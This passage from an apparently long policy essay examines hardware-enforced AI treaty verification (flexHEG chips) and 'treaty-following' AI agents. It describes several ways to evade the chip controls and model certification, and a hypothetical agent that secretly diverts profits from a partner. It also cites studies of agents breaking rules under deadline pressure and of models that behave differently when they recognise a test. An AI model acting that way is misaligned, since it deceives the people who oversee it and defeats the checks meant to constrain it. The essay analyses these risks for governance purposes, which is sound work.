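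None of these steps limits chips, training or research, so they would do nothing to prevent a large power shift. After the May summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for "AI safety in parallel", which he considers modest but vital (Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, because China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already accepted some of the burden.

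The talks could also prepare for stronger limits. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways to verify them. It also recommends building a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. If engineers from both countries could try to cheat its monitoring system, each government would learn how far it could trust the equipment before relying on it for security.

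## Chips that enforce an agreement

Even if inspectors catch a state breaking an agreement on AI, the other side may be unwilling to punish it if doing so would hurt its own interests. Punishment would be less necessary if AI chips blocked forbidden work. Patell and Guest call such a measure a foreclosure guarantee, because it makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible instead of only penalizing the breach.

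*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexHEG, a design for such chips. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

### A guarded chip

The design adds a guarantee processor to an ordinary AI chip. This small, separate computer sits between the chip and everything else, so it can examine the data and instructions going in and out. It can sign statements about what the chip has done and, if its owners or their governments choose, block work that breaks a rule.

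A sealed enclosure surrounds both parts. Fine wires could run through its walls, so drilling or cutting would change the wires' electrical properties and set off an alarm. The device would then erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip, for example with a surge of stored electricity.

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the basic software that controls a device. The processor accepts new rules only if they carry digital signatures from the parties named in the agreement, such as the American and Chinese governments. Each version expires, perhaps after three months, so an owner cannot keep using old rules by refusing to install new ones. Expiry also lets the signatories switch off a chip remotely, as the regular messages do in Bostrom's plan.

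### A forbidden training run

Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations unless both governments approve. A laboratory wants to use 3 × 10²⁶. It lists the 100,000 chips it will use and describes the planned calculation. The guarantee processors detect that the total is over the limit and check for a licence signed by both governments. There is none, so they do not start the calculation.

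The laboratory might try again by describing the run as smaller than it is. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the processors could catch this by counting operations. The processors start their counters at zero and exchange encryption keys, so that only chips in the declared group can read the group's data. Each processor counts its own chip's operations. Whenever a chip sends a result to another, its processor attaches a list of the chips that contributed to the result, with a count for each. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.

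Separate counts prevent the same work from being added twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the list shows 3,000 in total. With only a running total, chip A would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the group reaches the limit after about 39 days. The processors then block any operation that would take the model past it.

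The laboratory could save the unfinished model and enter it into a new run as if it were ordinary data. To prevent this, the processors could require either an auditor's check or a three-month wait before any large amount of outside data is used. A waiting period alone would only delay the laboratory's model by six months, because the laboratory could still reach 3 × 10²⁶ in three runs with two waits between them.

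A state could also train several models separately, each within the limit, and combine them into a system that sends each question to the most suitable model. The chips would detect only permitted runs. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less capable than a single large model, so a lower limit could partly make up for this loophole.

### Reporting a breach or blocking it

The same hardware could verify an agreement without enforcing it. After a permitted run, the processors would issue a signed statement that the run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design. A forbidden run could still go ahead, but the laboratory could not produce an honest statement that it had stayed under the limit, and rival governments would have to decide how to respond.

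Changes of government make promises of restraint unreliable, and chips that enforce an agreement would help with this. A new president could abandon a written limit on the first day in office, but chips that needed Chinese approval for new rules would keep applying the old ones.

Petrie and colleagues also suggest a compromise called a binding commitment, in which a state locks its own chips to a rule for a fixed period. Two rivals might each commit for two years and promise to renew six months before the end. If one failed to renew, the other would have six months' warning. Neither would have to give the other a say in its later rules.

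Chips can enforce only rules about things they can detect. A model that searches software for flaws performs much the same calculation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the idea and co-wrote the overview, had hoped that the chips could check every rule themselves without reporting anything to the authorities. He and his colleagues now think this probably won't be feasible in early versions, partly because nobody can yet define a safe model precisely enough for a chip to recognise one.

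### When breaking the agreement pays

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of whether two equal states would keep such an agreement. If either breaks it, the other does too, and they race until one dominates or a catastrophe ruins both. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Winning the race is worth W, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let p be the chance of catastrophe in a race, and let q be the chance that the state that broke the agreement first would win if there were no catastrophe. Breaking the agreement pays if

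W(1 − p)q > 1

In the paper's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. The state is then better off breaking the agreement only if it has more than a 74 percent chance of winning.

That chance depends on how long the state can race before its rival responds. Suppose, for illustration, that an even race gives each side a 50 percent chance and that each month of head start adds five percentage points. With three months, the state's chance is 65 percent, and breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.88, less than keeping it. With six months, its chance is 80 percent and breaking the agreement is worth 1.08. Other assumptions change the answer considerably:

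| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Chance of winning at which breaking pays | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 4.0 months |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 1.1 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 4.9 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

In the last case, a state would gain by starting a race in which neither side had a lead. Fast detection cannot preserve an agreement if both sides want to dominate that much and have little fear of disaster.

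Above a certain probability of catastrophe, p, no head start makes a breach worthwhile. The inequality implies a threshold of p = 1 − 1/W, where W is the value of winning, but the paper gives it as 1/W, which is correct only when W is 2. The error matters most for large prizes. If winning is worth 4, the paper's formula implies that the agreement is safe once the chance of catastrophe passes 25 percent, but the correct figure is 75 percent.

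The model also makes agreements look more stable than they would be, because it gives defeat the same value as catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 in the main example, breaking the agreement becomes worthwhile at a 61 percent chance of winning, which takes a head start of only 2.2 months.

A state that is already ahead may refuse to join. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning and values victory at 1.5, it expects to gain from the agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above one in six. Otherwise its rival would have to offer it more.

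Enforcement could shorten or lengthen the head start. If a state had to open its chips one at a time to unlock them, and could do 1,000 a day, unlocking a million would take almost three years, and its rival would have time to notice. But if it found a software flaw that unlocked all its chips at once, its rival's chips would still be locked. If the rival needed six months to unlock them, breaking the agreement would be worth 1.08. Under verification alone, the rival's chips have no locks, so it might respond within a month, and breaking the agreement would be worth only 0.74.

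The paper concludes that verification would probably be more stable than enforcement, unless a very brief breach could bring decisive advantage. This is surprising for a proposal whose main attraction is enforcement, but enforcement is dangerous if only one state can remove the chips' restrictions. Verification is also dangerous, because if the agreement collapses, both states have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

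### Preserving a balance of power

Chips could limit the size of each state's training runs, but the state with more chips could still run more copies of its model and use some of them to develop better algorithms. To stay equal, the two states would also have to cap their total compute, which requires locating and counting chips but not putting a guarantee processor in each one.

An agreement could instead forbid particular capabilities, such as designing weapons, while allowing work on medicine or ordinary software. The chips might require a standard test at intervals during training and stop if the model became too good at a forbidden task. But a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, and researchers do not yet have tests that reliably resist this.

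A leading state would probably prefer these narrower limits because they would let it keep most of its advantage. The weaker state has reason to want broader limits, since it might have little bargaining power left by the time AI had produced weapons that nobody had thought to forbid.

The chips could also make it safer to share a model. The leader could encrypt the weights so that they ran only on approved chips in its rival's territory. The rival could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. This would avoid much of the conflict between protecting a model from theft and giving a rival something it can keep. The arrangement would work only if the leader could not switch off the chips by refusing to renew their licences.

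Alternatively, each state could have that power over the other's chips. The weaker state could then threaten to withhold renewals unless the stronger one slowed down or shared its technology. This would be more believable than threatening to bomb data centres, because the state could reverse its decision the next day. But its rival would probably retaliate in kind, so both economies would still suffer.

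### Opening the box

Seals that only show whether someone has opened a chip could support verification, because a state that breaks a treaty secretly has to avoid leaving signs of tampering. Enforcement must also work against a state that has openly left the treaty and no longer cares who notices. That requires an enclosure that destroys the chip before an attacker can remove its restrictions.

Manufacturers already sell secure enclosures for small devices that hold encryption keys. In early 2025, four products had the highest rating under the main American standard, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. But Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available. They do not know the cost per chip, which is the figure that matters most for training, because a state would have to defeat the enclosures on thousands of chips to train a large forbidden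 model. It might need to open only one to steal the weights of a model it had received.

AI chips are also harder to seal than these smaller devices. One of Nvidia's recent chips gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must let air or liquid carry the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. The chips also fail often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones. If technicians could not open the enclosure for repairs, it would need spare chips inside, or its owner would have to discard it after a few failures.

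### Trusting the manufacturer

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. China could reasonably fear that an American guarantee processor contained a backdoor, a hidden way to control it. The backdoor might exempt American chips from the rules or introduce small errors into Chinese training runs. Stuxnet, a malicious program that secretly damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent.

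Publishing the design would help, because experts from both countries could study it and compare it with a random sample of chips that inspectors take apart. But sampling works much better against large frauds than small ones. If inspectors examine one chip in every 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10 percent chance if only 100 are compromised.

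Each side could also supply its own processor, and the chip would work only when both processors agreed. A backdoor in one processor could then stop the chip from working, but it could not allow a forbidden run. Both sides would also have to trust the enclosure around the two processors. They might place an American enclosure inside a Chinese one, though this would make cooling and repairs even harder.

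Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it has every reason to make them strong. *International Security Applications* advises against having each side build the other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licence system could let the maker disable its rival's chips.

### Who holds the keys

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring signatures from a set number of parties, such as five out of seven, to change the rules. No state could then rewrite the rules alone, but a majority could impose rules on the others, so major powers would probably insist on a veto.

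If the United States and China are the only signatories and both have a veto, they must also decide what happens if the current rules expire before they agree on new ones. They could require both signatures to extend the old rules. Either state could then shut down every chip covered by the treaty by refusing to sign, and a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the treaty's controls could use this to cripple its rival.

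If one signature is enough, neither state can coerce the other by withholding its own. But a state could agree to a stricter limit and secretly sign an extension of the old rules for chips it had reported as lost. Adding a third signatory and requiring two signatures would avoid both problems in some cases, but any two signatories could then combine against the third.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests keeping each government's signing key in a secure device that numbers every signature, so that the government could not approve two conflicting sets of rules, but it leaves the details to future research. The chips could also fall back on basic rules that always allowed small calculations and previously approved models. These rules would make a deadlock less damaging, but nobody could force owners to update them, so any flaw might be permanent.

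A signing key is also a valuable target for spies. If a change needs only one American and one Chinese signature, each state already has one key and has to steal only the other. Each government could reduce this risk by splitting its approval among several keys kept in different places.

### Old chips and new factories

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to build the system into all leading AI chips. Older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The estimate depends on rapid growth in the number of chips. When they wrote, the world's Nvidia computing power was growing 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide 43 percent of the total after one year and 8 percent after three. A treaty that slowed the growth of computing power would therefore keep older, unrestricted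 chips important for longer.

The same growth would let a state with its own factories escape the agreement. If it returned to making ordinary chips and its stock grew 2.3-fold a year, more than half of its compute would be unrestricted within twelve months. If inspectors were monitoring the factories, its rival could see the change and start making ordinary chips too. The chips would hold a determined state to its promise for a limited time, perhaps long enough to negotiate.

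Chips that enforce an agreement would constrain China for longer than the United States, which could replace them faster. China would therefore have good reason to demand a say in how American and allied chip factories operate, or to build up its own factories before signing.

Adding a guarantee processor to existing equipment would be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers and so can monitor large training runs. They propose a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million and think deployment could follow in two to four years if the new parts were easy to integrate. But an attacker could separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

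### Prototypes and the Chip Security Act

In April 2025 a flexHEG prototype could measure a chip's power use in detail, which helps show what kind of work the chip is doing. By then Nvidia had released an early version of confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can issue signed evidence of which software a machine is running. This version worked only within a single server, and Nvidia did not claim it could resist sophisticated physical attacks. These systems, like the data-centre monitors that Amodo and Lucid Computing have been developing, are much closer to verification than to enforcement.

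Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. In late 2026, American lawmakers were still debating a much simpler requirement in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect smuggling. Location checks have become a leading proposal for addressing that problem, according to CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would count as such a mechanism. The law might therefore change nothing about the chips themselves, and owners who knew when inspectors were coming could hide evidence of violations.

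The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Congress was considering this and two other chip-security bills for its annual defence bill. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to it, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

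Petrie and colleagues hope that export controls will create demand for secure chips, which states could later adapt for treaties. The Chip Security Act might help create that demand, but it would also make China associate chip security with American restrictions. Beijing had already denounced the plan to add chip controls to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China would probably insist on helping to design similar technology and on holding one of the keys before accepting it in a treaty.

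## AI agents built to obey a treaty

A chip can count the operations in a training run, but it cannot detect whether someone has ordered the AI running on it to cheat. Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote the Windfall Clause, has described how such orders could ruin a deal. In his scenario, the two companies leading the race to build AGI consider adopting the same safety measures and splitting the profits, so that neither has to rush. Each expects to own AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, that will be able to earn money, move it and argue in court.

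One of the companies might tell its agent to make its shareholders as rich as possible. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earned money and sent it straight to the shareholders. Suppose this company makes a profit of 100, its partner makes nothing, and they have agreed to split their profits equally. If the agent diverts 40, the company's accounts show only 60, and the partner receives 30 instead of 50. The partner would struggle to recover the rest even if it found out, because the money never passed through the company that owed it. The agent might also corrupt the courts that heard the dispute. A partner that foresaw this would probably refuse the deal.

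O'Keefe proposes that both companies use only law-following agents, which would refuse such orders. The companies would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding, and a neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, would check the agents and their training. If a term was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading. In a dispute, the companies could use only AI lawyers available to both. O'Keefe doubts that this would be foolproof, but thinks it would give each company much better reason to trust the other.

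*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) extended the idea to agents that obey human laws in general. According to *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026), the case for such agents is strongest when they work for governments. Legal immunities and pardons often protect officials from punishment, so governments rely heavily on preventing unlawful acts. An AI agent that simply did what its government wanted would have no fear of prison or disgrace to hold it back.

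### From laws to treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies this idea to promises between states. A treaty-following AI is an agent that obeys its state except when an order would break a designated treaty.

Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that ordinary AI agents would make treaties harder to trust. An official who is ordered to break a treaty may refuse, tell a journalist or worry about foreign sanctions. A loyal AI agent has none of these reasons to hold back. It might even break the treaty without an order if it judged that its state would benefit. Other governments could not easily tell whether the state had ordered the breach and might assume that it had, so even an honest state would struggle to make a credible commitment. They cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly when they could delegate a task to AI, and in which machines obeyed requests to cheat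 much more often than people did.

Developers would build the treaty into a treaty-following agent as a limit on what it may do, so its compliance would not depend on respect for law or fear of punishment. Patell and Guest's sovereignty clauses for model specifications would work similarly, but a treaty's terms would need both sides' consent.

This approach could avoid the power shift problem that weakens penalties, because an agent that checks only whether an act is lawful should reach the same result no matter how much its state would gain from the act.

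### One order, step by step

Suppose the United States has promised a partner a fifth of the computing time in its government data centres, and an AI agent schedules the work. Two years later, an official orders the agent to give the partner's share to an urgent weapons project for a month.

In the design Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it acts. It searches the treaty and finds the clause that promises the fifth and another that lets the United States suspend deliveries in a "national emergency". It then has to decide whether a late weapons project qualifies, so it considers the treaty's definitions and purpose, any later agreements and rulings on similar cases. Finally, it estimates the chance that the order would breach the treaty and compares this with the legal risk the treaty permits. If it puts the chance at 70 percent and the limit is 5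 percent, it refuses.

The agent could also suggest a lawful alternative, such as taking the time from the four-fifths that the United States kept for itself, or asking the partner to accept a delay in return for extra time later. If the emergency clause was unclear, the agent could consult a human lawyer before acting. It would record the order, the clauses it considered and its decision. Inspectors could check this record later, and other agents could reuse the reasoning for similar orders.

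A full legal analysis of every order would be slow and expensive. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could make quick judgements in routine cases, as law-abiding people do, and analyse only the doubtful ones in detail.

An agent that only refuses orders could not always keep a promise. If each month's delivery needed a new order, the United States could end the deliveries by not ordering the next one. The agent would have to continue the deliveries without being asked and refuse any order to stop. Maas and Olasunkanmi allow for treaties that compel agents to act, but a government may be much less willing to accept an agent that acts without orders than one that sometimes refuses them.

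### Who decides what the treaty means

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) already sets out rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter gives the words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also considers later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules of international law. If the meaning is still unclear, the interpreter may consult records of the negotiations. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts that it reflects existing law.

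Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could apply the same rules. The rule about purpose would help against evasion. Suppose the United States gave its partner a fifth of the computing time, but only on its oldest chips. If the treaty was meant to help the partner keep up in AI research, an agent applying that rule could identify this as a breach, even if the clause did not mention the chips' age.

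The rule about ordinary meaning is riskier. According to *Prompting from the bench* (2025), slight changes to the format of a question can lead language models to very different legal conclusions. If the agent refused an official's order, the official might therefore keep rewording it until the agent agreed.

A state could also tamper with the evidence an agent consults. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that has published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. A state could flood the internet with false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. Agents could guard against this by accepting only authenticated records. Even if the evidence were genuine, each state would probably want its agents to choose the most favourable reading of the treaty they could defend, so the two sides'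 agents might apply the same clause differently.

Alternatively, the parties could write their own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention allows. They could define the important terms and set up a special tribunal whose rulings the agents had to follow. The tribunal might also rule on hypothetical cases in advance, giving the agents precedents before a real dispute arose. Because AI can read very long documents, negotiators could write separate rules for individual data centres, if they had the time and patience to agree on them.

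International courts usually depend on the losing state to carry out their rulings, but treaty-following agents in that state's own workforce would carry them out directly. This would make the treaty's tribunal unusually powerful, so governments would be careful about creating one. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that states might withdraw if the tribunal strayed too far from what they had intended. They leave open what rights of withdrawal such a treaty should contain. If either side could leave with six months' notice, for example, the agents would guarantee only six months of deliveries.

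States may also dislike having their agents apply a treaty too strictly. Participants in the workshop on law-following AI noted that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, and that lawmakers may write rules without expecting anyone to apply them in every case. Governments sometimes accept a vague commitment because it leaves them some discretion, and might refuse it if their agents would enforce it strictly.

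### Who answers for the agent

If an agent breaks a treaty despite its training, the state using it might blame a malfunction and deny responsibility. International law does not yet settle whether an AI agent's acts count as acts of that state. The agent might also exploit this uncertainty. Maas and Olasunkanmi imagine it reasoning that the treaty binds only states and that, being neither a state nor an official, it is free to do as it likes.

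The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed the best-known rules on state responsibility in 2001. Under these rules, a state is responsible for the conduct of its official bodies, even when they exceed their instructions, and of others who act under its direction or control. It can also accept responsibility for someone else's conduct by adopting it as its own. A state is generally responsible for a breach whether or not it intended one.

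Maas and Olasunkanmi think these rules could cover AI agents, which depend on their state for instructions and computing power. One obstacle is the commission's comment that an act of state "must involve some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude from this that an AI agent's conduct cannot qualify as an act of state. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a person has usually deployed or instructed the agent, which may be enough. The parties could avoid this dispute by naming the agents in the treaty and accepting responsibility for everything they do.

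The agents would not need to be legal persons for this. O'Keefe and his co-authors would give law-following agents legal duties without personhood, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this arrangement with Spain's "entities without legal personality". Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a simpler arrangement in which the state keeps all the duties. They warn that making the agent a separate person in international law would blur its state's responsibility.

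Clear responsibility would make it harder for a state to excuse a breach, but a state with a decisive advantage could ignore the legal consequences. After a large power shift, a rival would have to rely on the agents themselves.

### What a rival would gain

Treaty-following agents could make benefit-sharing harder to revoke. A new government that wanted to stop sharing compute would have to retrain its agents, replace them or do their work some other way, because they would refuse an order to break the treaty. Its partner might notice in time to respond. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the method could make some promises "nearly irrevocable". They suggest it could also protect foreign investors under a plan like Bostrom's. For example, the agents that managed an AI company's share register might refuse to remove its Chinese shareholders.

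The agents would not have to be perfectly reliable. In the two-year example, the declining state prefers peace if it expects to get more than 20 from next year's prize. If the rising state promises 40, that condition is met when its agents have more than a one in two chance of delivering. If it promises 60, they need more than a one in three chance.

A promise not to destroy a rival has to be much more reliable, because the rival in the earlier example would accept at most a 10 percent chance of being dominated. If it is sure that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage and try to use it, the agents must have at least a 90 percent chance of stopping the attempt. Treaty-following agents could therefore help states share money or compute long before anyone should trust them to guarantee a state's survival.

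Agents built to obey a treaty might also make inspections less intrusive. Inspectors would normally need to see a lot of secret work to check that a government never orders its agents to attack another country's power grid. If the agents reliably refused such orders, inspectors could focus on checking that the government used only those agents, and its other orders could remain secret.

### How well models follow rules today

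AI has become good at many legal tasks. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams, but by spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 was earning several A+ grades, according to the workshop report. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a well-known international law contest. The judges gave them average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, but found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of 850 questions based on real legal work, also found that models still struggled with legal reasoning.

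An agent that understands a law may still break it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 ordinary office requests that they could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under European Union law. The best model acted lawfully 55 percent of the time and the worst 38 percent. Adding the relevant laws to the best model's instructions made almost no difference. The scores are rough because the researchers had to discard runs in which a model did not use the necessary tool, including about 70 percent of the runs in one category.

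*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. In every task, the models could choose between suitable pictures that anyone could use freely and similar copyrighted ones. When the request did not mention copyright, they chose a copyrighted picture in 38 to 50 percent of runs. An instruction to respect copyright reduced this to between 10 and 25 percent. The same instruction worked better on people, whose rate fell from 36 percent to between 0 and 7 percent.

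The researchers also examined 100 of the violations. In about 45 of them, the model had never opened the file information that contained the copyright notice. A treaty-following agent could similarly commit a breach because it never checked whether the treaty applied.

The experiment closest to the compute example is by Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, who had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required large purchases to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the fine for breaking it and the pressure from staff, and ran each combination 25 times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which five of the models obeyed the rule:

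| Model | Rule worded as a command, no fine mentioned | Same command, with a small and unlikely fine | Rule worded as information, small fine, urgent deadline, and an instruction to obey all laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 62 | 8 |

Mentioning a fine made some models less obedient, apparently because they began to compare it with the savings. The $2,400 fine equalled what the company would save by using the cheapest supplier, and the company was unlikely to have to pay it. A treaty that listed the penalties for a breach could have the same effect, so its drafters might be wise to leave the penalties out of the text that the agents use.

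Deadlines had an even worse effect. Without the instruction to obey all laws, every model fell to 9 percent or less when an urgent request was combined with a small fine and the weaker wording. An official who wanted the partner's compute would probably also call the order urgent, and in a real crisis that might be true.

These tests suggest that adding a treaty to an agent's instructions would not be enough to make it obey. But nobody had trained the models to put one text above every order, as a treaty-following AI would be, and developers have since released much stronger models. It is less clear whether more capable models will obey rules better. In the copyright test, GPT-5.2 broke the law less often than the older GPT-4o, but in the European test, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters (another name for weights) behaved more lawfully than versions with 14 and 32 billion.

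An agent that made 100,000 relevant decisions a year and obeyed the treaty in 99.9 percent of them would still break it about 100 times a year. A rival might mistake these errors for deliberate cheating, and a state that did want to cheat could hide its breaches among them.

The agents' records would help inspectors only if they were honest and complete. Okamoto and colleagues found that models mentioned the regulation in 96 percent of cases where they broke it, which would make most violations easy to find. But a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) tested models on customary international law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that the models described the correct legal method but did not apply it, relying instead on unsuitable sources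 such as reports by non-profit organisations.

Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that states may not need to know how an agent reasons. The states could test it on many cases until both were satisfied with its decisions, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of past rulings. After deployment, a second AI could check its work. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) used AI to find answers that conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the AI scored 89.8 percent on a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms. However, the comparison with a human judge is imperfect because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so an agent might pass every trial and still break the treaty in use.

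### Proving which model is running

After both states have tested and certified a model, the rival still has to know that the government is giving its orders to that same, unaltered model. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that their proposal creates this problem, and they list possible tools for addressing it but don't offer a finished solution.

Inspectors could compare the weights of the model in use with those of the approved model by using a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the weights. In practice, the code changes if anyone alters even one weight. A guarantee processor like the one in flexHEG could calculate the fingerprint whenever a chip loaded a model, sign the result and refuse to run the model if its fingerprint did not match the approved one. Inspectors would not need to see the weights or the government's orders.

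The fingerprint check would reveal retraining, but only on chips that performed it. A state that held the weights could copy them to other machines and cheaply train the copy to ignore the treaty. A matching fingerprint also proves only that the model is the certified one, so a model that already had a hidden loyalty when it was certified would still pass.

A government could also deceive an unaltered agent, for example by falsely telling it that the partner had agreed to give up this month's computing time or that the tribunal had permitted the change. To prevent this, the agent could accept such messages only if the partner or tribunal had digitally signed them. Inspectors would also have to check the agent's standing instructions, its tools and its copy of the treaty, because changing any of these could change its decisions.

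A state could also evade the treaty by dividing a forbidden task among several agents. One agent could mark the partner's chips as needing maintenance, and another could assign all spare chips to the weapons project. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might find its own part lawful even if the result plainly breached the treaty. The danger is smaller when the state has promised something the partner can measure, such as computing time, because the partner would soon notice that it was missing. After a secret cyberattack, the partner might never learn which state was responsible.

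Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest having every agent connect regularly to a certified server, which would compare some of the agent's decisions with those of an independent AI. The two states would then have to agree on who ran the server. If the leading state did, it could tamper with the checks. If its rival did, the rival might learn secrets or interfere with the leading state's agents. Shared control would reduce both risks but could lead to the same deadlocks as shared control of the keys to a chip.

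### Work done by other agents and by people

Even perfect checks on a state's certified agents would not show that it had no others. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that large data centres are hard to hide. This is more reassuring about training than about use, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. If China hid a project as large as the AI Futures Project thinks it could, that project could run a very large number of agents.

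A government could also ask a private company to do the forbidden work. Maas and Olasunkanmi mostly leave out private agents, but they suggest that a treaty could require each state to regulate them and take responsibility for their actions. This would close a legal loophole but give inspectors many more agents to check.

Human staff are harder to deal with, because the treaty-following design does not bind them. If the scheduling agent refused to cut off the partner, a technician could disconnect the partner's chips by hand. Maas and Olasunkanmi note, in comparing people with machines, that people may refuse or talk to the press. That could hinder a secret programme that needed thousands of workers. But a government needs only a few willing people to stop a delivery, and once it no longer fears its partner, it can do so openly.

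The agents would therefore constrain a state most if they did work that people could not take over. If they ran much of the economy and the state had no other agents, breaking the treaty without their help would be slow and expensive. But a government that foresaw this dependence would have good reason to keep an unrestricted model in reserve.

New models would create a similar problem even if nobody cheated. Developers replace their models often, so many generations of agents would have to keep a ten-year promise. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider requiring the agents that do AI research to make their successors obey the treaty too. They acknowledge that this might give the agents more access and authority than most states would accept, and that a misaligned agent could abuse that power. Barring changes to the certified model would avoid that danger, but the state would be tempted to abandon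 the model as better ones appeared.

The rival could instead insist on testing each new model before the leading state used it. But the model might be more capable than any of the rival's own, and able to hide its faults. Testing would also give the rival a veto over the leader's progress, which the leader would have less reason to accept as its advantage grew.

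## Programs that can read each other

A state that relies on treaty-following agents has to convince its rival that the agents will obey the treaty. Game theorists have studied an idealised case in which this is easy because each side hands its decision to a program, and the programs can read each other's code. Two selfish players can then cooperate even if they meet only once and no court enforces the deal.

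### Cooperation in a single game

Suppose two states each decide, once, whether to hold back from an AI race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and call holding back "cooperating" and racing "defecting". Because the states play only once, neither can punish the other afterwards. Punishment might also be impossible after a real race that gave one state a decisive strategic advantage.

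A one-sided promise does not help. If one state binds itself to hold back no matter what its rival does, the rival does best by racing, which earns it a payoff of 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no unilateral commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game, but commitments conditional on each other can.

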